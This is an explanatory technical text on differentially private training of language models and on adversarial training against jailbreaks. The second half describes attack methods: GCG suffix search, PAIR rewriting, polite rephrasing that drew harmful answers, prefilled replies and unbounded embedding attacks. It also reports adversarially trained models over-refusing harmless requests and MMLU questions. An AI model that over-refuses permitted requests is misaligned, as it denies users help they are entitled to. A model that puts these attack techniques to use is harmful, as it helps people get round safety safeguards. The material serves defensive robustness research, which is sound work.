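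Delta (δ) is an allowance for results that break the ε limit. It must be much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with a δ of about 1/N. The normally distributed noise in DP-SGD does not fail this catastrophically, because when a result exceeds the ε limit, a somewhat looser limit usually still holds.

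The definition of differential privacy compares training with a person's record to training without it, so it doesn't promise that nobody will learn anything about that person. If a model learns from thousands of patients that a drug causes headaches, someone can guess that a particular patient on the drug gets them. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this guess, because the model would have learned of the drug's effect without that patient's record.

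### What counts as one record

The guarantee depends heavily on what the developer chooses to count as a record. A record may be one training example, one document, or everything one person contributed. For language models it is often a fixed-length stretch of text. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, protected sequences of 512 tokens. This gives the full guarantee to someone whose only contribution is one short message, but far less protection to someone whose medical history fills twenty sequences.

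A rule called group privacy gives the guarantee for k records together:

(ε, δ) for one record becomes (kε, k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ) for k records

VaultGemma, a language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy, has ε = 2 for a single record. If δ is 10⁻¹⁰, the guarantee for a group of five records weakens to ε = 10 and δ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The largest change in an observer's odds rises from a factor of 7.4 for one record to 22,000 for five. For twenty records the factor is about 10¹⁷, which is no protection in practice.

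Making each person the unit of protection avoids this problem, but the developer has to know which texts belong to whom. Web pages rarely make that clear, and one person's message may contain another person's secret. Ponomareva and colleagues list the difficulty of choosing a unit as one reason differential privacy does not fully match what people expect when their writing ends up in a language model. Two models with the same ε can offer very different protection if they use different units.

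### DP-SGD step by step

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced the form of DP-SGD that most later work builds on. It repeats these steps:

1. Choose a random batch by including each of the N training examples with probability L/N, so that the batch has L examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
3. Clip the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a threshold C, scale it down to length C, and leave shorter ones alone.
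4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every coordinate of the sum. The noise has standard deviation σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by L and use the result to update the weights.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

Here is one step for a model with only two weights, with C = 1, σ = 1 and four examples.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
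|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.63 | (0.6, −0.2) |
| Sum | (3.9, 3.7) | | (1.5, 0.5) |

Without clipping, example 2 would dominate the update. After clipping, adding or removing any one example moves the sum by at most 1, and noise of about the same size makes such a change hard to detect. Suppose the random noise is (−0.7, 1.1). The noisy sum is then (0.8, 1.6), and the average is (0.2, 0.4). Without noise, the average would have been (0.375, 0.125), so the noise makes the update change the second weight more than the first, when it should change the first more.

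With 4,000 examples in the same proportions, the clipped sum is (1,500, 500). The same noise then gives an average of (0.3748, 0.1253), very close to the noiseless average of (0.375, 0.125). The noise only has to hide one example's contribution, whatever the batch size, so its standard deviation in the average is σC/L, which shrinks as the batch size L grows.

If the clipping threshold C is too low, clipping distorts the direction of the average gradient, but raising C also increases the noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Trying several settings on the private data also uses up some of the privacy budget, so a developer has to count those trial runs.

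### Adding up the privacy cost

Training takes many steps, and each reveals a little more about the training data. The simplest composition rule adds up the epsilons and the deltas. If every step had ε = 0.01, the total after 10,000 steps would be 100, which is too large for a useful guarantee. The true total is much smaller, for two reasons.

The first is amplification by sampling. An example can affect a training step only if it is in that step's batch, and the attacker does not know which examples the batch contains. If a step has ε = 1 for the examples in the batch and the batch is a random 1% of the data, the step's ε for the whole dataset is about 0.017. *Lap2* (2026) describes this as the main source of DP-SGD's strength.

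Random noise in different steps also partly cancels out, so the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps T. Abadi and colleagues devised a method of accounting that uses both facts. Within a certain range of settings, it gives

ε ≈ constant × (L/N) × √(T × ln(1/δ)) / σ

With batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the new method gave a total ε of 1.26 after 10,000 steps, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier method. After 40,000 steps, the new method gave 2.55, about double the ε for four times as many steps.

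The formula also shows that, with a fixed number of passes through the data, doubling L halves the number of steps and requires σ to rise by a factor of √2 to keep ε the same. The noise in each average still falls by about 29%, but the model gets fewer updates. More data avoids this tradeoff, since doubling N halves ε if the batch size and number of steps stay the same. Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that, with enough data and compute, a private model can often be almost as accurate as an ordinary one. Developers can now use scaling laws for differentially private training to estimate how much of each they need.

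A published ε is reliable only if its calculation matches how the model was trained. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, point out that most implementations shuffle the data and work through it in order, but report ε as if each batch were drawn at random. Shuffling has a weaker provable guarantee, so the reported ε may be too low.

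Ertan and van Dijk also prove that in one pass of M shuffled batches, the noise level σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M), or privacy is poor in the worst case. For M = 10,000 the minimum is 0.23. Below it, an attacker who sees every update can guess whether a given example was in the data and be wrong at most about 27% of the time, whether or not it was. That minimum is well below the σ of 2 to 8 that Abadi and colleagues used on handwritten digits, though it covers only a single pass. Someone who downloads a finished model sees only the final weights, and Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumption that attackers see every update, rather than to DP-SGD itself.

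### Memory and time

Ordinary training needs only the total gradient of a batch, which software computes without separating the examples. DP-SGD must compute the length of each example's gradient before adding the gradients together, because clipping the total would not limit what any one example contributes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing separate gradients for 1,000 examples would take 8 trillion numbers, or 16 terabytes at two bytes each.

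To save memory, developers can process a few examples at a time, which is slower, or use ghost clipping, which computes the length of each example's gradient without storing the gradient. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists computation and memory among DP-SGD's main drawbacks, along with its sensitivity to settings. The slowdown varies a lot. Abadi and colleagues found it modest for simple layers. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019), training an image model of 27 million parameters for 30 passes through the data took 8 hours normally and about four days with DP-SGD. Better software has since reduced such gaps, but DP-SGD still has to treat each example separately.

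### Why tampering cannot weaken the guarantee

The post-processing theorem says that if a training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is anything that someone computes from its result without going back to the private data. The proof is short. Let f be any operation on the weights, such as fine-tuning on new data, pruning, or an attack that tries to extract text. For any set S of outcomes, let T be the set of weights that f turns into something in S. Then

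Pr[f(M(D)) in S] = Pr[M(D) in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in T] + δ = e^ε × Pr[f(M(D′)) in S] + δ

The first and last steps describe the same event in different terms, and the middle step applies the definition of differential privacy. If f is random, the same argument applies to each possible outcome of its random choices. The guarantee holds regardless of how much computing power the attacker has or what else they know, even if someone invents the attack after the developer releases the model.

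An attacker who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals may well make it more likely to repeat memorized training data. But fine-tuning cannot raise the ε of the data that DP-SGD protected, because ε limits how much the weights contain about each record, and that limit also holds for the altered model.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that DP-SGD defends against someone who holds the parameters, while users of a deployed language model see only its outputs, so the developer gives up accuracy for more protection than necessary. This objection is reasonable for closed models but does not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can obtain.

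The theorem applies only if nothing else about the private data gets out. If the developer releases a second model trained on the same records, the privacy losses from the two models add up. If the second model was trained without differential privacy, the first model's ε is of little use as a measure of how well the people in the data are protected.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy gives little protection to facts that appear in many records. If someone's home address appears on fifty web pages, the group privacy rule multiplies ε by fifty, so a model trained with ε = 2 may learn the address as easily as it learns the name of a capital city. Removing duplicates before training helps with exact copies but not with different pages that mention the same address.

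The guarantee also does not cover text that users put in a prompt, because that text was never part of the training data. A model can therefore repeat a confidential document that someone pasted in. Records used in a later fine-tuning run are unprotected unless whoever fine-tunes the model uses DP-SGD again.

The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful capabilities, because they rarely depend on any single document. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) warns that someone may use a differential privacy guarantee to justify releasing a model without further review, even though the guarantee does not address content safety or fairness.

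### Why rare cases need memorisation

Private training usually lowers accuracy. Abadi and colleagues' network classified 98.3% of handwritten digits correctly when trained without differential privacy, but 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. On CIFAR-10's photographs, accuracy fell from about 80% to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2, even though the researchers had pretrained part of the network on other images, which they treated as public.

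Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some of this loss is unavoidable. In the training set for a bird classifier, for example, most photographs show common species in ordinary poses, but a long tail of rare species and odd angles appear only once or twice. Suppose only one image shows a certain rare kind of bird. That kind may be so rare that no user will ever submit another example, or it may make up roughly one in n of all images, where n is the size of the training set, in which case learning it from the single example will improve the model's answers on later ones. One image isn't enough to tell which case applies, so the most accurate strategy is to learn every such example.

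Feldman calls this memorising a label. A model has memorised an example's label if it labels the example correctly after training on it but probably would not have without it. This is broader than reproducing text word for word. How much memorisation matters depends on how long the tail is. Feldman considers 50,000 kinds of image, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 images, about 17% are the only ones of their kind. A learner that does not fit the training data well has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, whose error rate with ten classes would be about 15%.

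Differential privacy restricts exactly this kind of learning. By the definition, the chance that a model gives a certain answer after seeing an example is at most e^ε times the chance that it would have given that answer without the example, plus δ. If the other data offer no clue, the model without the example can only guess. Therefore

chance of being right on a case seen once ≤ e^ε × chance of a correct blind guess + δ

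With ten equally likely answers, the limit is 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. Above ε = 2.3 it exceeds 100% and no longer restricts anything. Language offers many more possible answers. With 100,000 equally likely ones, the limit is still only 3% at ε = 8. The formula applies equally to a patient's diagnosis and the date of an obscure treaty, so if each appears in only one record, a private model will have difficulty learning either.

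It is uncertain how much of the loss in real models this explains. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such theorems apply to typical datasets. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* also proves that in two idealised language-learning tasks, (ε, δ)-differential privacy does not reduce the rate at which errors fall as the data grow. This is compatible with Feldman's result, which concerns rare cases in a dataset of fixed size. Feldman expects better methods to recover some of the lost accuracy.

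### Who bears the loss

Rare cases are spread unevenly among people. In Feldman's model with 5,000 kinds of examples, a privacy limit equivalent to ε of about 1.8 adds 1.5 percentage points of error for a group with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points for a group with 10,000.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured a much larger difference. They trained a network on about 6,000 images of each handwritten digit except 8, for which they kept only 500. Differential privacy with an ε of 6.2 lowered the share of 8s the network recognised from 97% to 77%, but the share of 2s only from 99% to 98%. In other experiments, accuracy fell more for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English, which were also scarce in the training data.

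Clipping and noise together cause the drop in accuracy on 8s. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and their gradients stayed large because the network classified them poorly. Late in training, the average gradient had a length of about 110 for 8s and 11 for common digits, and clipping cut both to 1. The 8s therefore lost most of the extra influence that would have corrected the network's errors, and noise obscured much of what remained. With clipping alone or noise alone, accuracy on 8s was still 93%. Larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap but raised ε, and longer training did not help.

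Feldman's limit cannot explain a loss this large. There were 500 examples of the digit, and the definition of differential privacy hardly restricts what a model may learn from a group of 500 records. Most of the drop must come from DP-SGD rather than from the definition itself. An experiment by Ramesh and colleagues supports this. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At ε of 13 or less, it learned none, not even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes, although the definition would have allowed it to. However, there were only thirty facts, and noise does the most damage when data are scarce.

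The smaller group does not always lose more accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found exceptions in two datasets about people and suggests that the model and the complexity of each group's data matter as well as group size. Groups that lose accuracy may also get less privacy. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated a separate ε for each training example in CIFAR-10. Cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, had an average ε 44% higher than cars, the class with the highest accuracy.

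Developers can reduce the part of the accuracy loss that comes from DP-SGD by using more data, larger batches and better settings. These changes don't help the model learn a fact that appears in only one private record. For that, the developer has to accept a larger ε or find the same fact in public data that needs no protection.

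## Experiments with adversarially trained language models

The min-max formula defines a training goal, but it doesn't provide a practical way to attack text or guarantee that a model trained against one attack will withstand another. Since 2024, researchers have reduced the compute needed to attack language models enough to run attacks during training. Protection against attacks not used in training has been less reliable, and some of the trained models became much less useful.

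### Why text is slow to attack

The small steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) do not work on text, because tokens are discrete. The gradient is only a rough guide to which tokens to swap, so an attacker has to try many swaps and run the model on each. The attacker cannot try every string, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ strings of 20 tokens.

The best-known automated attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches in this way for a string that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) reports that GCG takes 20 minutes to attack one request on a 7-billion-parameter model, using an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, generating new attacks for a short training run of 500 updates, with eight requests in each, would take over 1,300 GPU-hours.

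### Training on searched prompts

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced, saves time by reusing attacks. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Pick eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Update the weights so that a fixed refusal becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The same update includes ordinary conversations, to keep the model useful.
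4. After every 50 updates, restart a fifth of the pool from scratch, so that the attacks stay varied.

Adversarial training of Mistral 7B, a base model, ran for 500 updates and took 16 hours on eight A100s (128 GPU-hours). The GCG attack then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety training.

Those are two different models, so the figures do not show what R2D2 changed. A better comparison is Zephyr 7B, an assistant built from the same Mistral model with similar training but without attacks during training. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested both on 40 harmful requests. GCG succeeded on 75% of them with Zephyr and on none with the R2D2 model. The success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, fell from 60% to zero.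 But PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in plain language, succeeded on 87.5% with Zephyr and still on 40% or 60% with the R2D2 model (the paper gives both figures).

Mazeika and colleagues noticed the same weakness in R2D2, which helped against every attack they tried but less against PAIR and two others that differ most from GCG. They suggest that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

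### Attacks on word embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the embeddings because, unlike tokens, they can be changed by small amounts. For each harmful request, they used ten gradient steps to shift the embeddings so that the harmful reply became more likely, with a limit on how far each embedding could move. They then updated the model's weights to train it to refuse despite these changes.

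The shifted embeddings don't correspond to actual words, so it was unclear whether this training would help against real prompts. The researchers tried two versions. CAT (continuous adversarial training) mixes the attacked requests with ordinary conversations, as R2D2 does. CAPO penalises the model for drifting from its original replies instead of using ordinary conversations. In both versions, the researchers froze the original weights and trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the network.

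The training used none of the three attacks in the table. Each entry gives the attack success rate before and after training, in per cent, on the same 40 requests.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B), CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B), CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 |
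| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

So robustness to shifted embeddings carries over to text, at least for GCG and AutoDAN. Against PAIR, the results range from excellent to almost useless, and the experiment doesn't explain why Zephyr gained so much more than Mistral. The zeros are also uncertain, because an attack that fails on all 40 requests could still have a true success rate of about 7%.

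The gains in robustness came from the attacks used during training. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the CAPO training on Gemma and Phi-3-Mini without attacks, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points. Training Gemma with a weaker attack, of one step instead of ten, made it about equally resistant to GCG, but it lost slightly more of its general ability.

### Refusing the wrong things

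The R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%. But Xhonneux and colleagues found a drawback that this score doesn't reflect. A chat model normally receives each message inside a template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. Safety tests include the template, but the usual MMLU procedure leaves it out. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while the untreated models they checked, including Zephyr, refused none.

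They also wrote 40 harmless requests with the same grammar as the harmful ones in the training data, such as "Tell me a story". The R2D2 model answered 17 of them. It would tell a story when asked "Could you please", but it would also explain how to build a bomb when asked that way. Nearly all the harmful training examples were blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse blunt commands.

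This kind of over-refusal therefore comes with a security vulnerability. Polite wording alone got harmful answers from the R2D2 model 12.5% of the time and from Mistral with CAT 15% of the time. For Mistral with CAT, polite wording succeeds nearly as often as GCG and requires no search.

CAT and CAPO caused less over-refusal in most models. Gemma and Mistral still answered all 40 harmless requests after training. Phi-3-Mini answered 39 before training, 26 after CAT and 36 after CAPO. Zephyr with CAT answered nearly all the harmless requests but refused 217 MMLU questions, so testing with a short list of harmless prompts can easily miss over-refusal.

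### Attacks on hidden layers

Latent adversarial training attacks the model by altering its internal activations instead of its input. Later layers represent text more abstractly, so a single change to their activations may have the same effect as many different prompts. No prompt can produce some of the altered activations, so training covers a wider range of states than chats can produce. Supporters see this as an advantage because the wider range may include the effects of prompts that nobody has found yet.

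Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used attacks that simply made the right answer less likely, with no particular wrong answer in mind. They compared latent attacks with attacks on the input or the embeddings:

- With an image classifier, they tested 18 kinds of attack that played no part in training. Latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy 68% more than input attacks did. Most versions of the classifier trained on input attacks became more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than before.
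- With a classifier that looks for descriptions of injuries in text, the advantage over embedding attacks was only 1.1%, measured on deceptive examples that people had written.
- With Llama 2 7B Chat, latent training did as well as embedding attacks or better at making undesirable text less likely. They did not test jailbreaks.

They also found latent training harder to set up, because the results depended on which layer they attacked and they had no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

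Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted attack in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The attack alters the activations in four layers to make a specific harmful reply more likely, and the model learns to refuse despite the change. They added this method to refusal training that already included embedding attacks, and tested Llama 3 8B with six kinds of prompt. The figures are StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how fully and usefully a model complies with harmful requests.

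| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PAIR | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| AutoPrompt (an older token search) | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| GCG | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
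| Average | 0.196 | 0.060 | 0.018 |

Refusal training without any attacks produced about three quarters of the average improvement. Adding attacks to the training removed most of the remaining vulnerability. The benefit of adding them was clearest against PAIR, because refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to it. In the CAPO experiments, by contrast, training without attacks produced almost no improvement. How much an adversarial method seems to add therefore depends on how good the ordinary refusal training was, and a study that doesn't test that training alone may overstate the method's benefit.

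The loss in usefulness was small. MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues penalised any change in the model's predictions on harmless conversations, and found that this generally preserved ability better than training on the conversations themselves. CAPO similarly penalises drift from the original model, which may be why it caused much less over-refusal than CAT in Phi-3-Mini, although the two preserved Gemma's conversational ability about equally well.

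After reading replies by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, for some attacks, most of the successes recorded by the grading program were false positives. Some of the remaining scores may therefore be too high. However, the researchers also found prompts by hand that got past the trained model.

### Mixed methods and the work of 2026

Embedding attacks are quick, but a small shift in the embeddings may not resemble what PAIR does when it rewrites a whole request. One remedy is to train on both kinds of attack, as Dékány and colleagues did in MixAT (2025). According to Fu and Wang's *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), MixAT uses both jailbreak prompts and shifted embeddings as training examples and improves on continuous attacks alone. But combining methods can make training unstable, as Sheshadri and colleagues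 found when they tried to add latent attacks to R2D2.

Fu and Wang also tried to explain why embedding attacks help against real text. They analysed a simplified transformer that works out a linear relationship from N examples in its prompt, while an attacker alters M of the examples by up to ρ each. For a model trained against embedding shifts of size up to r, they proved that

error under attack ≤ A × (1 + M·ρ²/N²) × (sum of s⁴) / (s_min⁴ + r⁴) + B

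A and B are constants. The s values are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. The smallest of them is s_min. A larger r makes the fraction smaller, so training against bigger shifts in the embeddings lowers the limit on errors caused by changes to the input.

This is suggestive but far from a guarantee for chat models. The formula gives only an upper bound on the error, so reducing the bound does not prove that the error falls, and B remains however large r becomes. The embedding matrix also changes during training, so the s values may change with r.

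The formula suggests that very large and very small singular values are both harmful, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread and called the result ER-CAT. They tested CAT and ER-CAT on six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, with six attacks and 100 harmful requests. Both methods greatly reduced attack success in most cases. On Mistral 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4% with CAT and 7.6% with ER-CAT, and PAIR's fell from 56% to 12.2% and 16.2%, respectively.

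The loss of usefulness was far larger than the earlier papers suggested. Fu and Wang had a language model compare each tested model's replies to ordinary requests with those of an older reference model, and counted how often it preferred the tested model's replies.

| Model | Original win rate | After CAT | After ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
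| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT did much better than CAT on Vicuna and Mistral but worse on the other four models. Of those four, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 became harder to attack in exchange, but Llama 3.1 lost 16 points of win rate with no consistent gain in robustness. Varying the strength of the new penalty had no clear effect, which is odd if the singular values drive the improvement. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser cancels out most of the difference.

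Different tests probably explain part of the gap between these losses and the earlier ones. Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT lowered Mistral's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by less than four points. A model can choose the right option and still write poor answers, and people mostly use chat models to write answers. The training settings also differed, and the results for Llama 3 8B with latent attacks suggest that heavy losses are avoidable. The trade-off between robustness and accuracy that theorists debate for image classifiers therefore also appears in language models, but its size depends heavily on the method and the model.

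*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation and memory needed for latent training. The method freezes the network and trains only a small low-rank correction to its activations, at most 0.02% of the parameters. It also runs the search for attacks on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons removed from its feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Together these changes cut computation per training step by 29.6% on average and peak memory by 57% to 74%. The memory saving may matter more for a small team, since memory use determines which GPUs can run the training.

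The low-rank version of latent training takes less compute but protects less well. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model, 2% after full latent training and 15% after the low-rank version. Removing half the neurons instead of a quarter made the slimmed-down copy nearly useless for training, and GCG's success rate against Pythia 1.4B, the smallest of the three models, rose to 89%. The correction must also cover enough of the prompt. On Pythia, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token, compared with 26% when it covered the last 20.

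All of these results come from classifiers. The Llama figures come from classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where each review has one correct label out of two. A chat model has to refuse some requests and write useful replies to the rest, and no experiment has yet shown that the low-rank method can preserve both abilities.

### What the training costs

The table uses models of similar size where possible. MT-Bench tests conversational ability and is scored here out of 10. A pass is one run of the network, forwards or backwards, on one example.

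| Method and study | Model | Compute | Usefulness | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues) | Mistral 7B | 128 GPU-hours | MT-Bench 6.0, against 6.5 for Mistral's own assistant | 42.5%, in a later test |
| CAT (Xhonneux and colleagues) | Mistral 7B | 234,000 passes, about 42 minutes on one A100 | MT-Bench 6.7 → 5.8 | 100% → 100% |
| CAPO (Xhonneux and colleagues) | Phi-3-Mini | 553,000 passes | MT-Bench 8.1 → 7.5 | 97.5% → 90% |
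| Embedding and latent attacks (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 9 times plain refusal training; under 12 hours on one GPU | MT-Bench 8.4 → 8.3 | 100% → 99.8% |
| CAT (Fu and Wang) | Mistral 7B | 16 minutes | Win rate 91% → 16% | Not measured |
| ER-CAT (Fu and Wang) | Mistral 7B | 18 minutes | Win rate 91% → 29% | Not measured |
| Low-rank latent training (He and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B classifier | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per step, against 1.7 × 10¹⁴ for full latent training | Accuracy 98% → 98% | Not applicable |

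Estimates of how much computation the newer methods save over R2D2 vary widely. Xhonneux and colleagues put R2D2 at 166 million passes, about 700 times as many as CAT and 300 times as many as CAPO. But they assumed that R2D2 takes 2,000 updates, and Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the ratios to about 180 and 75. Counting passes also exaggerates the practical difference. Sheshadri and colleagues' method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. On the film reviews, He and colleagues measured a 5- to 22-fold gap between full latent training and a version of R2D2.

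There is a saving by any of these measures, but even R2D2 uses little compute compared with pretraining. If each pass handles 256 tokens, R2D2's 166 million forward passes through a 7-billion-parameter model come to about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is less than 0.04% of the compute used to pretrain Qwen3-8B, and the same estimate for CAT gives less than a millionth. A developer with enough compute to pretrain a model therefore has enough to train it adversarially. The stronger objections to making adversarial training a default are that some of these runs badly damaged conversational quality and that finding settings that avoid this takes work.

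### Attackers who adapt

Most of these studies ran existing attacks with their usual settings. A determined attacker would study the defence first and design an attack to get around it. Xhonneux and colleagues did try a published attack that its creators had adapted to leading safety-trained models. It succeeded on every request with the original Phi-3-Mini and on none after CAT or CAPO. This is good evidence that the training protects against that attack, but they did not redesign the attack for models trained on shifted embeddings.

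Defences often look much weaker after such a redesign. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues (October 2025) tailored attacks to 12 recent defences and got past them more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of them. The 90% figure covers the defences as a group, so it does not give the success rate against R2D2 or CAT in particular. It is still a good reason to treat the low numbers in this section as results only for the attacks that researchers ran.

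Someone who holds the weights can also feed numbers straight into the embedding layer without finding words to match. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this attack on their own adversarially trained models, which resisted shifts of the size used in training better than the originals did. When they removed the size limit, the attack broke every model. Casper and colleagues (2024) use latent perturbations to prepare a model for unfamiliar prompts, and they state that the method is not meant to stop attackers who can reach the activations. For an open-weight model, adversarial training therefore protects mainly against people who type prompts, including the customers of a company that runs the model as a service.

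### Resistance or a higher price

A defence that eventually fails may still be useful if breaking it takes more effort than the result is worth. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow this idea from computer security and measure how many FLOP an attacker uses before succeeding on half of a set of harmful requests. They ran GCG, PAIR and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates against ten models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with up to ten attempts per request.

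How much harder the larger model was to break depended on the attack. With GCG, breaking the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters took 20 times as much compute as breaking the 0.5-billion version, but with the templates it took only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can choose the method that needs the least compute, so the smaller figure is the better measure of the protection that size adds.

None of the ten models had R2D2, continuous or latent training. The closest is Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, whose developers used reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. Compared with the standard Qwen3-4B, it gave these results:

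| Attack | Success within ten attempts | Compute to succeed on half the requests (trillion FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% → 75% | 31 → 45 |
| Templates | 86% → 83% | 21 → 25 |
| GCG | 36% → 67% | Never reached → 189 |

The safety training made plain-language attacks somewhat harder and GCG attacks much easier. R2D2 shows the opposite pattern. It was trained on GCG attacks and remained weak against PAIR, which uses plain language. Both models improved most against the kind of attack used in their training.

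In absolute terms, none of these attacks takes enough computing time to deter an attacker. A run of GCG on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or roughly one to three minutes per request, and the other two attacks took 9 to 18 seconds. A prompt that works on one copy of the weights also works on every other copy.

There are signs that adversarial training does more than increase the compute an attack needs. Mazeika and colleagues let GCG run for longer against their R2D2 model, and it still could not find strings that made the harmful reply likely. More compute also stopped helping when Ehghaghi and colleagues built attack strings on a small model and tried them on a larger one. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%. However, a different attack can succeed within seconds even when an adversarially trained model has resisted the first one in the longest runs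 anyone has tried.

### Small models and short lists of attacks

No language model in these training experiments had more than 8 billion parameters, while Inkling has 975 billion. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the compute to try models with 70 billion parameters. The evidence on whether size matters is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within six families and found no link between size and robustness, but GCG was clearly less effective against the larger Qwen2.5 models. Both comparisons concern how well models resist attacks to begin with, so they do not show how much a large model would gain from adversarial training or how much usefulness it would lose. A larger model might be better at telling a disguised harmful request from a harmless one, which would reduce over-refusal, but none of these experiments tested that.

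The studies test few attacks, and mostly the same ones. GCG appears in nearly every study and PAIR in most, so a method can look good across the literature by resisting two or three well-known attacks. The harmful requests overlap too. Both CAT studies trained and tested on different parts of HarmBench, and the grammar problem in R2D2 shows how a model can rely on such similarities. Averages can also hide weak spots. Breaking Qwen3-4B-SafeRL with templates took about five times as much compute for harassment, the hardest type of harm to obtain, as for help with cybercrime, the easiest, whereas a developer worried about serious misuse would want the reverse.

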